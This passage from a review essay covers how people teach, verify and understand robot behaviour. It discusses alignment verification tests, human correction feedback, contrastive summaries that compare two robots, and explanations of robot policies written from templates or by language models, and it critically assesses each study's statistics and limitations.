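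The robot's weights don't have to match the person's exactly. For the delivery robot in the town with three streets, any penalty between 8 and 12 for a close pass leads to the same routes. Its owner could ask whether it would accept an 8-second delay to avoid one close pass, then whether it would accept a 12-second delay. If it would accept only the 8-second delay, its penalty must be between 8 and 12, and it will take the owner's preferred routes everywhere in town.

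The robot must strictly prefer one option in both cases. With a penalty of exactly 12, the pass and the 12-second delay would score the same, and the robot might choose either. With weights of zero, every route would score the same. Brown and colleagues therefore exclude reward functions that allow the wrong behaviour as well as the right one.

Brown and colleagues prove that a short test can verify exact alignment if the person can ask about the weights in the robot's reward function, its rewards for particular states, its estimates of future reward or its preferences between trajectories. They assume that the robot acts optimally for some reward function and that this function is a weighted sum of features the person also uses. Under further assumptions, watching the robot in two specially designed environments is enough to verify exact alignment across an infinite family of environments.

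If the cup robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, its reward function doesn't use the same features as the teacher's, and the guarantee no longer applies. And because the test checks the robot's objective but not its capability, the robot might answer every question about laptops correctly and then hit one that its camera missed.

Errors can also come from the person's own reward function. Brown and colleagues suggest that when people can't write this function down, a program could first infer it from their answers to questions and then generate the test. If that program also failed to learn that the teacher cares about laptops, the test would not check for this, and the robot would pass.

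### What teachers do with what they see

People also teach robots by correcting them when something goes wrong. Many learning algorithms treat a correction as a sign that the robot was making a mistake, and no correction as a sign of approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's corrections fit these assumptions.

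In the experiment, 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it tried to put 64 shapes into holes of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. For half the participants, the robot was on course to succeed in 75% of trials, and for the other half in 25%. Its movements were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading about where it was heading. Participants believed it was learning from their corrections, but its movements followed a fixed plan.

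People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and miss some of its mistakes, and would correct the incompetent one when it didn't need it. People were also more sensitive to errors by the competent robot, both when its movements were legible (p = 0.0015) and when they were predictable (p = 0.0055).

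One possible reason is fatigue. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 trials and the competent one in 16, so supervising the incompetent robot took much more work. People may also have given up on a robot that never seemed to improve. Either way, an algorithm that treats silence as approval would make the most mistakes with an incompetent robot, which has the most to learn.

Legible movement doesn't solve this, and it may make corrections harder to interpret. People who put more physical effort into a correction generally made a more precise one, as many algorithms assume. But with the incompetent robot, this relationship was weaker when its movements were legible than when they were predictable (p = 0.0075).

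Teachers can also believe that a robot is learning when it isn't. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies and classified each one by how often the robot updated what it had learned. The categories ranged from never to continuously, with once at the end of a session and after each attempt in between. They then classified the same studies by how often the teacher would think the robot was learning.

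The two often differed. In some studies, robots that learned nothing used scripted responses or eye movements that made them look attentive. People responded by exaggerating their movements or changing their timing, although this could not affect what the robot did later. A teacher in this position feels the lesson is going well, and a questionnaire would probably record it as a success.

When robots learned only after the session, teachers couldn't see what the robot had taken from their examples, so they tended to give similar ones repeatedly. A robot can help by showing more of its learning process, for example by asking questions or comparing its behaviour before and after feedback, but this may also demand more of the teacher. Dallas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and effort. They compared studies with different robots and tasks, so other differences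 between the studies could explain some of these patterns.

### Whether the robot learns a better reward

Since a robot can seem to be learning when it isn't, the best test of transparency is whether it improves the reward function the robot learns. In Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey's first study with a real arm, people had a better impression of the lesson, but there was no clear improvement in what the robot learned. The 2023 review includes a more encouraging case study, in which people taught an arm by guiding it while the system used several channels to show them what it was learning. Habibian and colleagues conclude that this feedback improved the interaction for both the people and the robot.

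Merker and colleagues measured the learned reward more directly. Their method first looks for features the teacher may have neglected. A feature the teacher was attending to should vary little between demonstrations. For example, the cup might always stay within a few degrees of upright while its distance from the laptop ranges from 8 to 60 cm.

What counts as a large variation depends on the feature, so the program first simulates demonstrations by teachers who attend to each feature and by teachers who ignore it. Suppose variation this large occurs in 5% of simulations where the teacher attends to the laptop and in 40% where the teacher ignores it. If the teacher was equally likely beforehand to attend to the laptop or ignore it, there is an 89% chance that the teacher ignored it. The program makes this comparison for every combination of features, after a language model removes those that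 few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork.

The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. If the teacher cares about the laptop, the new demonstrations should show how far away to stay. Otherwise, the distance should keep varying.

Finally, the robot learns from both sets of demonstrations, but gives each feature a different weight in each set. The probability of a trajectory τ is

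P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where βᵢ represents how much attention the teacher paid to feature i. For the laptop, β is low in the original demonstrations and high in the new ones. For the other features it is the other way round. If β were zero, the demonstrations would provide no evidence about that feature's reward weight θ. The robot would then not mistake a lack of attention for a lack of concern.

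In simulations of the cup task, this method generally needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the reward than asking about random features did. It performed almost as well as a version that was given the features the teacher had neglected.

The researchers then tested the explanations with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told participants to keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and from people. Before asking for more demonstrations, the robot named the feature it was unsure about, showed a trajectory based on what it had learned, or gave no guidance. Each participant tried all three versions, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features.

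The learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.016 when the robot showed a trajectory and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). An improvement of 0.021 is about 2% of the range of rewards among the test trajectories.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from how the robot used the demonstrations. When it gave all features equal attention weights, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after an explanation, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the uneven weights in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the uneven weights are justified only after an explanation, because otherwise the robot can't know what the teacher was attending to. That is reasonable, but the study gives little evidence that explanations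 improve the demonstrations themselves.

People did teach differently after an explanation, though. Most reported concentrating on the feature that the robot had named, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features. This may be why the reward got worse when the robot treated all features alike. After watching a trajectory, people often misidentified what the robot was unsure about, even though a trajectory can show exactly what the robot will do.

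The learned reward improved but people's impressions did not, unlike in Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey's study. Average workload did not differ significantly between explanations (25.6 out of 100), trajectories (28.3) and no guidance (28.1). Five people preferred the explanation, five the trajectory and two no guidance. Some of those who chose the trajectory found it easier to correct a specific movement than to respond to a description.

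The explanations in this study always named the correct feature because the researchers had chosen which one to neglect. In ordinary use, the program would sometimes name the wrong one. A teacher might then spend three more demonstrations keeping the cup upright, which the robot already did well, while the robot continued to ignore the laptop.

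## Contrasting summaries that show how two robots differ

Someone who has given a robot extra demonstrations has to decide whether to keep the version from before or after them. A buyer comparing two delivery robots faces a similar choice. Watching a behaviour summary of each robot may not be enough, because two good robots can produce summaries that look alike.

Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, trace this to methods such as HIGHLIGHTS choosing clips for each robot separately. Two competent delivery robots will probably both treat an approaching van as important and speed up to get clear of it. The buyer then sees the same escape twice, even if the robots behave differently almost everywhere else. If the two summaries show different scenes, the buyer still can't tell what either robot would have done in the other's scenes.

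### Scenes in which two robots disagree

Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, chooses clips for both robots together. One robot, the leader, acts in a simulator, and at every step the program checks which action the other robot would take in the same state. When the actions differ, the program lets the other robot act on its own for a few steps and records the states it reaches. The program then returns it to the state where they disagreed, and it follows the leader until the next disagreement. Afterwards the robots swap roles, because the leader determines which situations arise.

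Two robots can disagree far too often for anyone to watch every case, so the program ranks the disagreements by Q-value. Each robot's Q-values are only its own estimates, on a scale that depends on its reward function and training, so the program first rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

Q′ = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

The value V of a state is the leader's highest Q′ there plus the other robot's highest Q′. The score of a disagreement is the difference in value between the states that the two robots reach after the same number of steps apart:

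score = |V(leader's last state) − V(other robot's last state)|

The program checks the last states because even a strong disagreement can make no difference to where the robots end up. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, with each giving the other's choice a low rating, yet both end up in the same place.

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, disagree in three places. The values are invented, with A's estimate first in each sum:

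| Disagreement | Value of where A ends up | Value of where B ends up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes a lamp post on the left, B on the right | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 |
| A takes the main road, B an alley with a locked gate | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A takes a quiet detour, B drives through a crowd | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0 |

The program would show the alley, which a buyer should know about. It would leave out the crowd, because the robots' opposite ratings cancel out in the sum. A disagreement scores highly only if the robots' combined ratings put one outcome well above the other. This scoring suits a buyer looking for the more capable robot, but it can hide a difference in priorities.

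The summary shows five disagreements, with both robots on screen at once. To avoid near-duplicates, the program rejects pairs of trajectories that overlap too much with ones it has already chosen.

### Better players and different drivers

Amitai and Amir first tested whether the summaries help people identify the better of two programs. The programs played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river with floating logs. The expert program averaged 110,000 points, one that was worse at detecting oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the expert's training averaged 50,000. The 74 participants saw either a separate HIGHLIGHTS video of each program or DISAGREEMENTS videos of both, and chose the better player in each of the three pairs.

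People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS videos struggled, and some thought the expert was indecisive, probably because of a single clip in which its frog jumped around between logs. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on every pair (p < 0.0001 for the two pairs that included the expert, and p = 0.018 for the other).

The groups differed in more than the choice of scenes, though. The DISAGREEMENTS group got two videos for each pair, one with each program as leader, so they saw each program in ten scenes instead of five. They also saw both programs handle the same situation side by side, which might have helped even if the scenes had been random. The right answer for the two weaker programs is also a little doubtful, because their averages of 55,000 and 50,000 come from only ten games each.

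The other study asked 45 participants to compare the priorities of simulated motorway drivers. One driver prioritized speed and the right-hand lane, another prioritized distance from all nearby cars, and the third prioritized speed and a clear road ahead. Every participant saw both kinds of summary and said which driver in a pair gave a particular factor more priority.

DISAGREEMENTS did better than HIGHLIGHTS on one pair of drivers (p = 0.014), but mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping driver happened to show it in the right-hand lane. DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question about the other pair, though not significantly (p = 0.187). In some of the DISAGREEMENTS clips, the driver that favoured a clear road had an empty lane, so it went faster than the other driver and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. With only five clips, one coincidence can mislead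 people, whichever method picks them. Most participants found the two methods equally useful, and the summaries made no significant difference to confidence or satisfaction in either study.

### Telling priorities from ability

A buyer who sees two robots part ways may want to know whether one of them is worse at the job or just has different priorities. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built on an earlier version of DISAGREEMENTS to separate the two. Their program records disagreements in the same way, then counts one as a difference in preference only if it meets three conditions:

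- Both robots are sure of their choice. The program converts each robot's Q-values into probabilities, and the average probability of the two favourite actions has to exceed 0.8.
- Both robots rate the state where they split up about equally, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Ten steps later, each robot rates its own position about as highly as the other robot rates its own, again to within 0.1.

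Here each robot rates only where it ended up. In the crowd example, A rates the quiet detour 0.8 and B rates the crowd 0.8, so the disagreement meets the last condition. In the alley example, A rates the main road 0.8 and B rates the locked gate 0.3, which suggests a difference in ability.

The researchers tried this on a simplified version of Huang and colleagues' merging task. They compared a cautious driver with four others whose reward functions put increasing weight on making progress. The driver with the lowest weight merged behind the other car, like the cautious one, and none of their 1,490 disagreements counted as a preference. The other three merged in front, and each disagreed with the cautious driver 2,000 to 3,000 times. Of these disagreements, 182, 216 and 927 counted as preferences, with the largest number for the driver with the most weight on progress.

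The program also correctly found no preferences when it compared each driver with another trained for just as long on the same reward function, or with a barely trained one. The equally trained pairs still disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times. Disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two robots' preferences, and some kind of filter is essential.

This filter can miss dangerous defects because it relies on each robot's rating of its own position. Suppose B's camera misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, and B drives straight at them while A steers around. B will still give high ratings to its choice and to where it is heading. If those ratings are close enough to A's, the program will classify the defect as a difference in preferences. The test with the barely trained driver didn't cover this case, since a well-trained robot can still have a poor camera.

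Gajcin and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people either. The explanations list the features on which the drivers' end positions differ. For example, the cautious driver prefers states with smaller x, y, heading and speed. A buyer would need these differences translated into everyday language.

### Searching for scenes that pull two robots apart

Checking whether two robots choose different actions works only if there is a short list of actions. A real robot can usually steer at any angle. If A turns by 10 degrees and B by 10.1, this check counts them as disagreeing, so they would disagree almost everywhere. A designer could ignore differences below some tolerance, but would have to choose the tolerance by hand for each task, and the choice could greatly change the summary.

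*Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) avoids the problem by measuring how far apart two robots get over a whole trajectory. It also criticizes earlier methods for offering little guidance on which situations to try. For example, if two robots differ only when a crowd closes in from both sides, a simulator that moves people at random may take a long time to produce that crowd.

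Their program runs two copies of a simulator, with one robot in each. At every step it chooses an event, such as how the pedestrians move, and feeds it to both copies. Each robot then responds according to its own policy. The events can change anything in the scene except the robots themselves, and the same sequence of events always produces the same result. Any difference between the two trajectories is therefore due to the robots.

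The program measures the difference in two ways. The action divergence at one step is the sum of the squared differences between the robots' actions:

d_a = Σ (action of robot 1 − action of robot 2)²

The state divergence is the same sum for the robots' final states:

d_s = Σ (final state of robot 1 − final state of robot 2)²

Both sums run over all the numbers that describe an action or a state, such as speeds or positions in two directions.

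Action divergence isn't enough by itself, because robots can act in opposite ways at every step without getting anywhere. Suppose two robots start side by side on a narrow path and make four moves, in metres, with forward as positive:

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total action divergence | Final gap | State divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 | 4 × 2² = 16 | 0 m | 0 |
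| Drifting apart | +0.5 each time | −0.5 each time | 4 × 1² = 4 | 4 m | 4² = 16 |

The shuffling robots score four times as high on action divergence, but they finish where they started, so a viewer would see both moving back and forth in the same spot. The other two robots would look completely different from each other after four moves.

The search therefore uses both measures in its reward:

- At each step before the end, the reward is d_a.
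- If either robot reaches its goal, the scene ends and the reward is α × d_s.
- If time runs out first, the reward is β × h, where h is an optional rule of thumb that the designer can add to guide the search.

The designer also sets α and β. If both scenes in the table ended with a robot at its goal, the totals with α = 1 would be 16 for the shuffling pair and 20 for the other. With α = 0.5 they would be 16 and 12, so the search would choose the shuffling pair. It would choose the more informative scene only if α were above 0.75. This method avoids the hand-set tolerance, but the choice of α can still change which clip people see.

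The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to find high-scoring scenes. Like the algorithm that Wehner and colleagues used to find alternative trajectories, it explores branches that look promising or have rarely been tried, but here each branch is a sequence of events in the scene. The program keeps a list of the best sequences found so far. Engineers had already used this kind of search to look for failures in self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and Du and colleagues adapted it to look for contrasts between two robots.

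### Choosing a robot for a crowd

For the test, a simulated robot had to cross a space with ten pedestrians and reach the opposite corner without touching anyone. The researchers saved the robot's policy after 5, 7.4 and 12 million training steps. These versions earned average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. For each pair of versions and each of two routes, the program picked the scene with the highest score, which made six clips. Six more clips served as the baseline, with the pedestrians' movements chosen uniformly at random.

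The researchers recruited 40 people online. Each person first saw pairs of robots and chose the better one in each pair, then watched clips of all three pairs and ranked the three robots. The totals show that everyone judged clips of both kinds.

| Task | Random scenes | Searched scenes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two robots | 65 of 120 (54%) | 114 of 120 (95%) | 50% |
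| Ranking all three robots correctly | 12 of 40 (30%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 17% |

With random scenes, people did little better than guessing on the pairs. People also called the choice "very easy" more often with the searched scenes (56% of cases) than with random scenes (28%).

How easy people found the ranking depended on which robots they were comparing. With random scenes, 80% agreed that they could easily tell the worst robot from the middle one, and searched scenes didn't improve on this (about 70%). For the middle and best robots, searched scenes raised agreement from 35% to about 80%. Du and colleagues suggest that as robots improve, they handle most ordinary scenes equally well, so random scenes are less likely to show their differences. This is plausible and a good argument for searching. But these figures measure how easy the task felt, and each person was rating an order they had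 chosen themselves, which was often wrong.

Du and colleagues report no significance tests, and they count three answers from the same person as three separate results. But the gap between 54% and 95% is so large that chance would be very unlikely to produce it, even if each person's three answers counted as one. For the ranking, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.03 in the least favourable case.

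The small number of clips is a bigger concern. Everyone judged the same few scenes, so the study gives good evidence about those clips but much weaker evidence about the next six the program might find, and recruiting more people would not have changed that.

The choice of robots also made the question unusually clear. All three were snapshots from one training run, so the later ones were probably better at most things. Robots from different manufacturers are more likely to have different strengths. One might be better in dense crowds and the other at getting round corners, and a single clip could make either look superior. The reward gives a scene the same score whether the better robot arrives and the worse one gets stuck or the other way round. The 95% suggests that the better robot did better in the clips people saw, but if two robots are closely matched, the scene with the largest gap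 might show a rare mistake by the better one.

Uniform random scenes are also a weak baseline. They resemble what people would see by watching a robot for a while, so comparing against them is a fair test of whether searching is worth the effort. But that comparison doesn't test whether the search improves on DISAGREEMENTS, or on showing the same number of critical states for each robot.

A more basic limitation is that the search favours large differences, whether or not they are typical or harmful. Suppose A goes round the left side of a crowd and B goes round the right. If they are 4 metres apart when A arrives, the state divergence is 16, although both routes are fine. In another scene, A just misses a child and B, 30 centimetres to one side, hits the child. The state divergence there is only 0.09, so the program would show the harmless detour instead. The reward also has no term for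 how likely the pedestrians' movements are, so a clip may show crowd movements that would never happen in practice.

Someone who can pick the better robot also doesn't necessarily know when it will fail, and the study didn't test whether participants could predict failures. A related method, differential adaptive stress testing, searches for scenes in which one system fails and the other doesn't. Clips of those scenes would be more useful to someone supervising the robot, at least for failures that the other robot avoids.

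Researchers now also rank general-purpose robots by having people compare them side by side. Evaluators in *RoboArena* (2025) try two policies on the same task and say which they prefer and why. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), these comparisons are double-blind, and RoboArena combines them into a ranking. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), people compare paired videos of simulated robots, and their judgments count only after they get at least eight of ten practice pairs right.

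Evaluators in *RoboArena* considered more than success when comparing two robots. One preferred a robot that picked an object up on the first try over one that dropped it and tried again, although both finished the task. Another preferred the robot that moved more decisively when neither had quite succeeded. These preferences are sensible, but judging by decisiveness misled the people who rejected the expert Frogger player because it seemed indecisive.

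### Old and new versions of the same robot

People who train a robot have particular reason to compare two versions of it, because feedback can make it worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people notice when this happens. Participants trained a program that moved around a small board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The program gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step.

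In each of five rounds, participants watched the program and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then proposed replacing it with the policy from a small, ready-made set that best matched the corrections so far. The replacement might fetch the blue ball on the board where the person gave feedback, but walk through lava on others.

The analysis covered 280 people in four groups. One group only read that the program had changed and had to accept the update. The other three watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the versions on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. The third group's view is a contrasting summary like Du and colleagues', except that the difference is measured in points instead of distance, so a detour that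 didn't change the score would not count.

People who saw the board with the largest difference were best at judging which version was better on average across 18 boards. Their advantage was greatest when the update was harmful. They judged 72.7% of these cases correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the feedback board (p = 0.0002). Guessing between the two versions would give about 50%. The researchers attribute the low score to people's tendency to assume that feedback always helps, even though they had told participants that an update could make the program worse.

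People who saw the feedback board were better at judging whether the update had helped on that board, and they could see more clearly how their corrections had changed the program. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations hardly differed between the groups.

Some evidence also suggests that participants who had seen the largest differences trusted their programs more appropriately. At the end, participants could let their program play for a bonus or play themselves. In that group, people who let the program play had better programs than people who didn't (p = 0.006). This was not true of any other group.

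The test statistics for the judgments are too large for an analysis with one score per person, so the researchers must have counted every round separately. This probably makes the p-values for those judgments too small, although a gap of 30 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

This method would be harder to use with a real robot. To find the most revealing board, the system calculated both versions' scores with the true reward function. A system that had this function could reject harmful updates by itself. In practice, it would have to use a reward function learned from the same feedback as the update. If the robot had wrongly learned to ignore laptops, a version that passed close to one would score as well as a version that kept away, so the scores wouldn't lead the system to show that scene. Du and colleagues choose scenes by the distance between the robots, which doesn't depend on a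 reward function and might catch the mistake.

### Using contrast to learn about one robot

So far, viewers have had to choose between two robots. Contrast might also help people predict how a single robot will behave. This idea comes from variation theory, an account of classroom learning.

In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that moved unnaturally, turning its wrist first and its shoulder last. One group watched 14 videos of the arm reaching for different places, much as HERB's observers had. A second group saw the arm reach for only seven places, but each video was paired with one of a different unnatural movement, shoulder first, and a label showed which was correct. A third group had no training. In each of six tests, participants then picked the arm's movement from a wrist-first, a shoulder-first and a natural reach.

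Without training, people were right only 2.0% of the time, because they nearly always chose the natural reach. Accuracy was 52.4% after ordinary examples and 70.2% after contrasting ones, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.08). For start or end positions that people hadn't seen in training, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 72.4% (p = 0.01). This result is more interesting because HERB's observers had not improved on positions left out of their training.

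Both p-values look too low. The 0.08 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.16. The test behind the 0.01 has 78 degrees of freedom, though the two groups had only 40 people in total, so it seems to count two scores from each person as independent. The contrast group also had an advantage, because one of the three answer options was the shoulder-first movement they had already seen labelled as wrong. They may have learned to reject that movement without learning much about how the arm moves. Testing them with a new wrong answer would help show whether they had.

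The alternative can also come from the robot itself. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) showed people what a program did alongside what would have happened if it had chosen another action. People understood the program's preferences significantly better when they saw this comparison together with a breakdown of the expected rewards than when they saw either one alone.

Another option is to describe a new robot by how it differs from one that people already know. For example, a buyer might be told that this year's delivery robot acts like last year's, except that it waits at kerbs. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested this idea in a maze. Participants memorised the rule followed by a player called Alice: go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something is in the way. They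 then predicted another player's moves using a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions. Every branch of the complete tree ended in a move, whereas some branches of the contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice" instead.

The contrastive tree was never significantly better. When both trees were large, or the complete one was smaller, people answered faster with the complete one. Even when the contrastive tree was about half the size, it made no significant difference to speed or accuracy. The researchers suspect that keeping Alice's rule in mind took as much effort as the shorter tree saved. They also had to keep the trees small enough to fit on a screen, and a contrast might be more useful for a policy too complicated to write out in full.

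This doesn't contradict Amitai and Amir's results, because the tasks are different. To choose between two robots, people need to know only where the robots differ, but to predict a robot's next action, they also need to know what it does in the many states where it acts like every other robot. The participants could also see the tree as they answered, so the study tested how well people can use a contrast and provides little evidence of what they would remember from one.

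Verbal contrasts have had similarly mixed results. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), a program answers the question "why did you do this instead of that?" by leaving out every reason that applies equally to both. In one example, a program that fetches coffee has six reasons for using its own staff card, but only two explain why it didn't use a colleague's: it had its own card, and it preferred to use that one.

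The final analysis covered 104 people, who read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. They received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (for the pancake robot, for example, 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.0, p = 0.009). But neither kind led to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation. When participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

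Participants rated their trust and how well they felt they understood the systems, so the ratings can't show whether anyone could predict the systems better. The study does suggest that the usefulness of a contrastive explanation depends on the alternative it assumes. When the pancake robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that is a reason for either method. Winikoff suspects that many participants hadn't thought of tossing it and recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

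## Success rates, failure descriptions and explanations in words

A clip can show only what a robot has already done. The owner of a household robot that runs on a foundation model may ask it to do something nobody has recorded it doing, such as lifting the lid off a hot pan. The owner then has to rely on being told what rule the robot follows, what it plans to do, why it can't do what the owner wants, or how often it is likely to succeed.

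### Answering questions about a controller

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built an early system that describes a robot's policy in plain language and answers general and specific questions about it. They point out that even a co-worker who can read the robot's code may not find the relevant behaviour in it, especially if statistical methods produced the controller. According to Habibian and colleagues, the robot fills in sentence templates from its learned policy. For the delivery robot, a template like "I leave the street when ..." might end with "there are at least three people ahead and the detour is short".

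Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on controllers made of hand-written conditions and on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, using either a table of values or neural networks. They present it as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults, which could include faults that a stuck arm can't show by moving. But a demonstration shows only that the system can produce an answer. A separate test is needed to find out whether the answer helps the listener predict what the robot will do.

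An answer can also be true but misleading. Suppose the delivery robot's owner asks when it stops, and it answers "when there is a person in front of me". This describes the policy correctly, because the robot stops whenever its camera detects a person. But the owner will naturally take the answer to include people in dark clothing at dusk, whom the camera may miss.

Later systems let the person reply. In an example from Habibian and colleagues' review, someone tells a robot "do not inspect parts based on size", and the robot temporarily changes its policy to comply.

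### Summaries written by a language model

Templates limit a description to patterns that a designer thought of in advance. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, instead used a language model to look for patterns. Their method runs a program in its environment for 50 episodes. At each step, a set of rules describes in a sentence or two what the program observes and does, such as where the nearest key is and that the program turned left. The language model then receives the full record, with the rewards earned so far, a description of the task and a request for a concise summary of the program's policy.

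A language model gives a different summary each time, so the researchers generated ten and measured how similar they were in meaning. They kept the one fifth closest to the average, because the closest summaries tended to be too general and the most distant ones focused on details of particular episodes.

The method was tested on seven programs in small grid worlds. Three had to find a key and unlock a door. One of these was efficient, one could see only the squares right around it, and one acted at random. The summary described the short-sighted program as moving forward until it met an obstacle, then turning and following the wall on its right.

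Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each program they were assigned and wrote their own summaries. With half marks for partial matches, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the points in the generated summaries. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the generated summaries contained little invented content. However, 82% could mean that 18% of the points were wrong, or that 36% were only partly right. All three students who assessed one program rejected the statement that it "frequently checks for walls".

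The researchers then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 people. Each person watched two minutes of one program's full episodes, then rated a text summary and a video summary of that program. The text scored higher on every measure, including clarity and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the program's overall behaviour.

In a second task, participants got either text or video summaries of the three key-finding programs and then had to identify each program among three new clips. Both groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly on any program (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). People with the text were more confident only about the short-sighted program (p = 0.0008). The strong preference for text is therefore poor evidence that people learn more from it. The task was fairly easy, since it takes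 little understanding to tell a random program from an efficient one.

Several participants liked the text because it explained why the program acted as it did. These explanations call for caution, because the language model was given only a record of observations, actions and rewards, without access to the program's neural network. Any reason it gave was therefore a guess, much like a human viewer's, but in a more authoritative tone. The summary also can't mention a danger that never came up in the 50 episodes.

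### Choosing what to say first

Someone who meets a robot in a corridor may only want to know what it is doing now. The obvious answer is to list the steps of its plan in order, but the first few steps are often the same whatever the robot is trying to do. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose the steps that tell the listener most. Their method keeps a model of what the listener thinks the robot might be doing, and gives each possible statement o the score

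log P(o | the robot's plan) − log (average of P(o | plan) over all the plans the listener considers possible)

A statement scores highly if it fits the robot's real plan and few others. Suppose a bystander thinks the delivery robot is equally likely to be making any of four deliveries. All four plans include leaving the shop, two include crossing the bridge, and only one includes stopping at number 12. If the robot is equally likely to mention any step of its plan, then "I will leave the shop" leaves the probability of the true plan at 25%. Mentioning the bridge raises it to 50%, and mentioning number 12 raises it to 100%. The robot should therefore mention number 12 first, although it will stop there last.

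Ten people each read a robot's plans on a screen for 12 warehouse scenes. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half the scenes it also had to recharge. Participants read each plan one sentence at a time and guessed the robot's goal from three options, or said that they didn't know. When the most informative steps came first, 85% of guesses were right after about two sentences, or 20% of the plan. To do as well, people needed about half the plan in reverse order and nearly all of it in normal order. They reached the right answer significantly earlier with the informative order than with the normal order (p = 0.0014) or the reverse order (p = 0.04).

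The method consistently began with the objects and the exit, which practically make up the goal that people had to guess. A robot could convey the same information by stating its goal, but the study didn't compare the method with that. The best order also depends on what a person needs to know. An operator standing in the robot's way needs to know its next move, and the normal order is probably better for that.

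### Finding the mismatch behind a question

When a robot won't do what a person wants, its plan is of little use to them. Researchers in automated planning treat explanation as model reconciliation, which means finding the difference between the robot's model of the world and the person's, then telling the person about it. Many of these methods assume the robot already knows what the person believes. The method in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead infers those beliefs from the person's question.

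Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why it can't do something, a language model picks out the action and the object, then looks for them in the robot's own records. There are four kinds of mismatch:

| What the user wrongly assumes | Example | What the robot explains |
|---|---|---|
| It knows this kind of object | Grasping a toy pineapple | The object is not in its database |
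| It has located the object | Grasping a purple mug | It doesn't currently detect the mug |
| It has learned the action | Cutting an apple | It has no training in cutting |
| It can do the action now | Pouring into a mug | It has to be holding the bottle first |

If the records show that the action is already possible, the robot tells the user so.

The user can then disagree. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user might reply that it is closed, and the program corrects its record. If the robot hasn't detected a mug, it can suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the mug to its records, and the user steers the arm to the mug to show where it is. Users can't repair the general gaps this way, because teaching the robot a new skill or kind of object often takes an expert.

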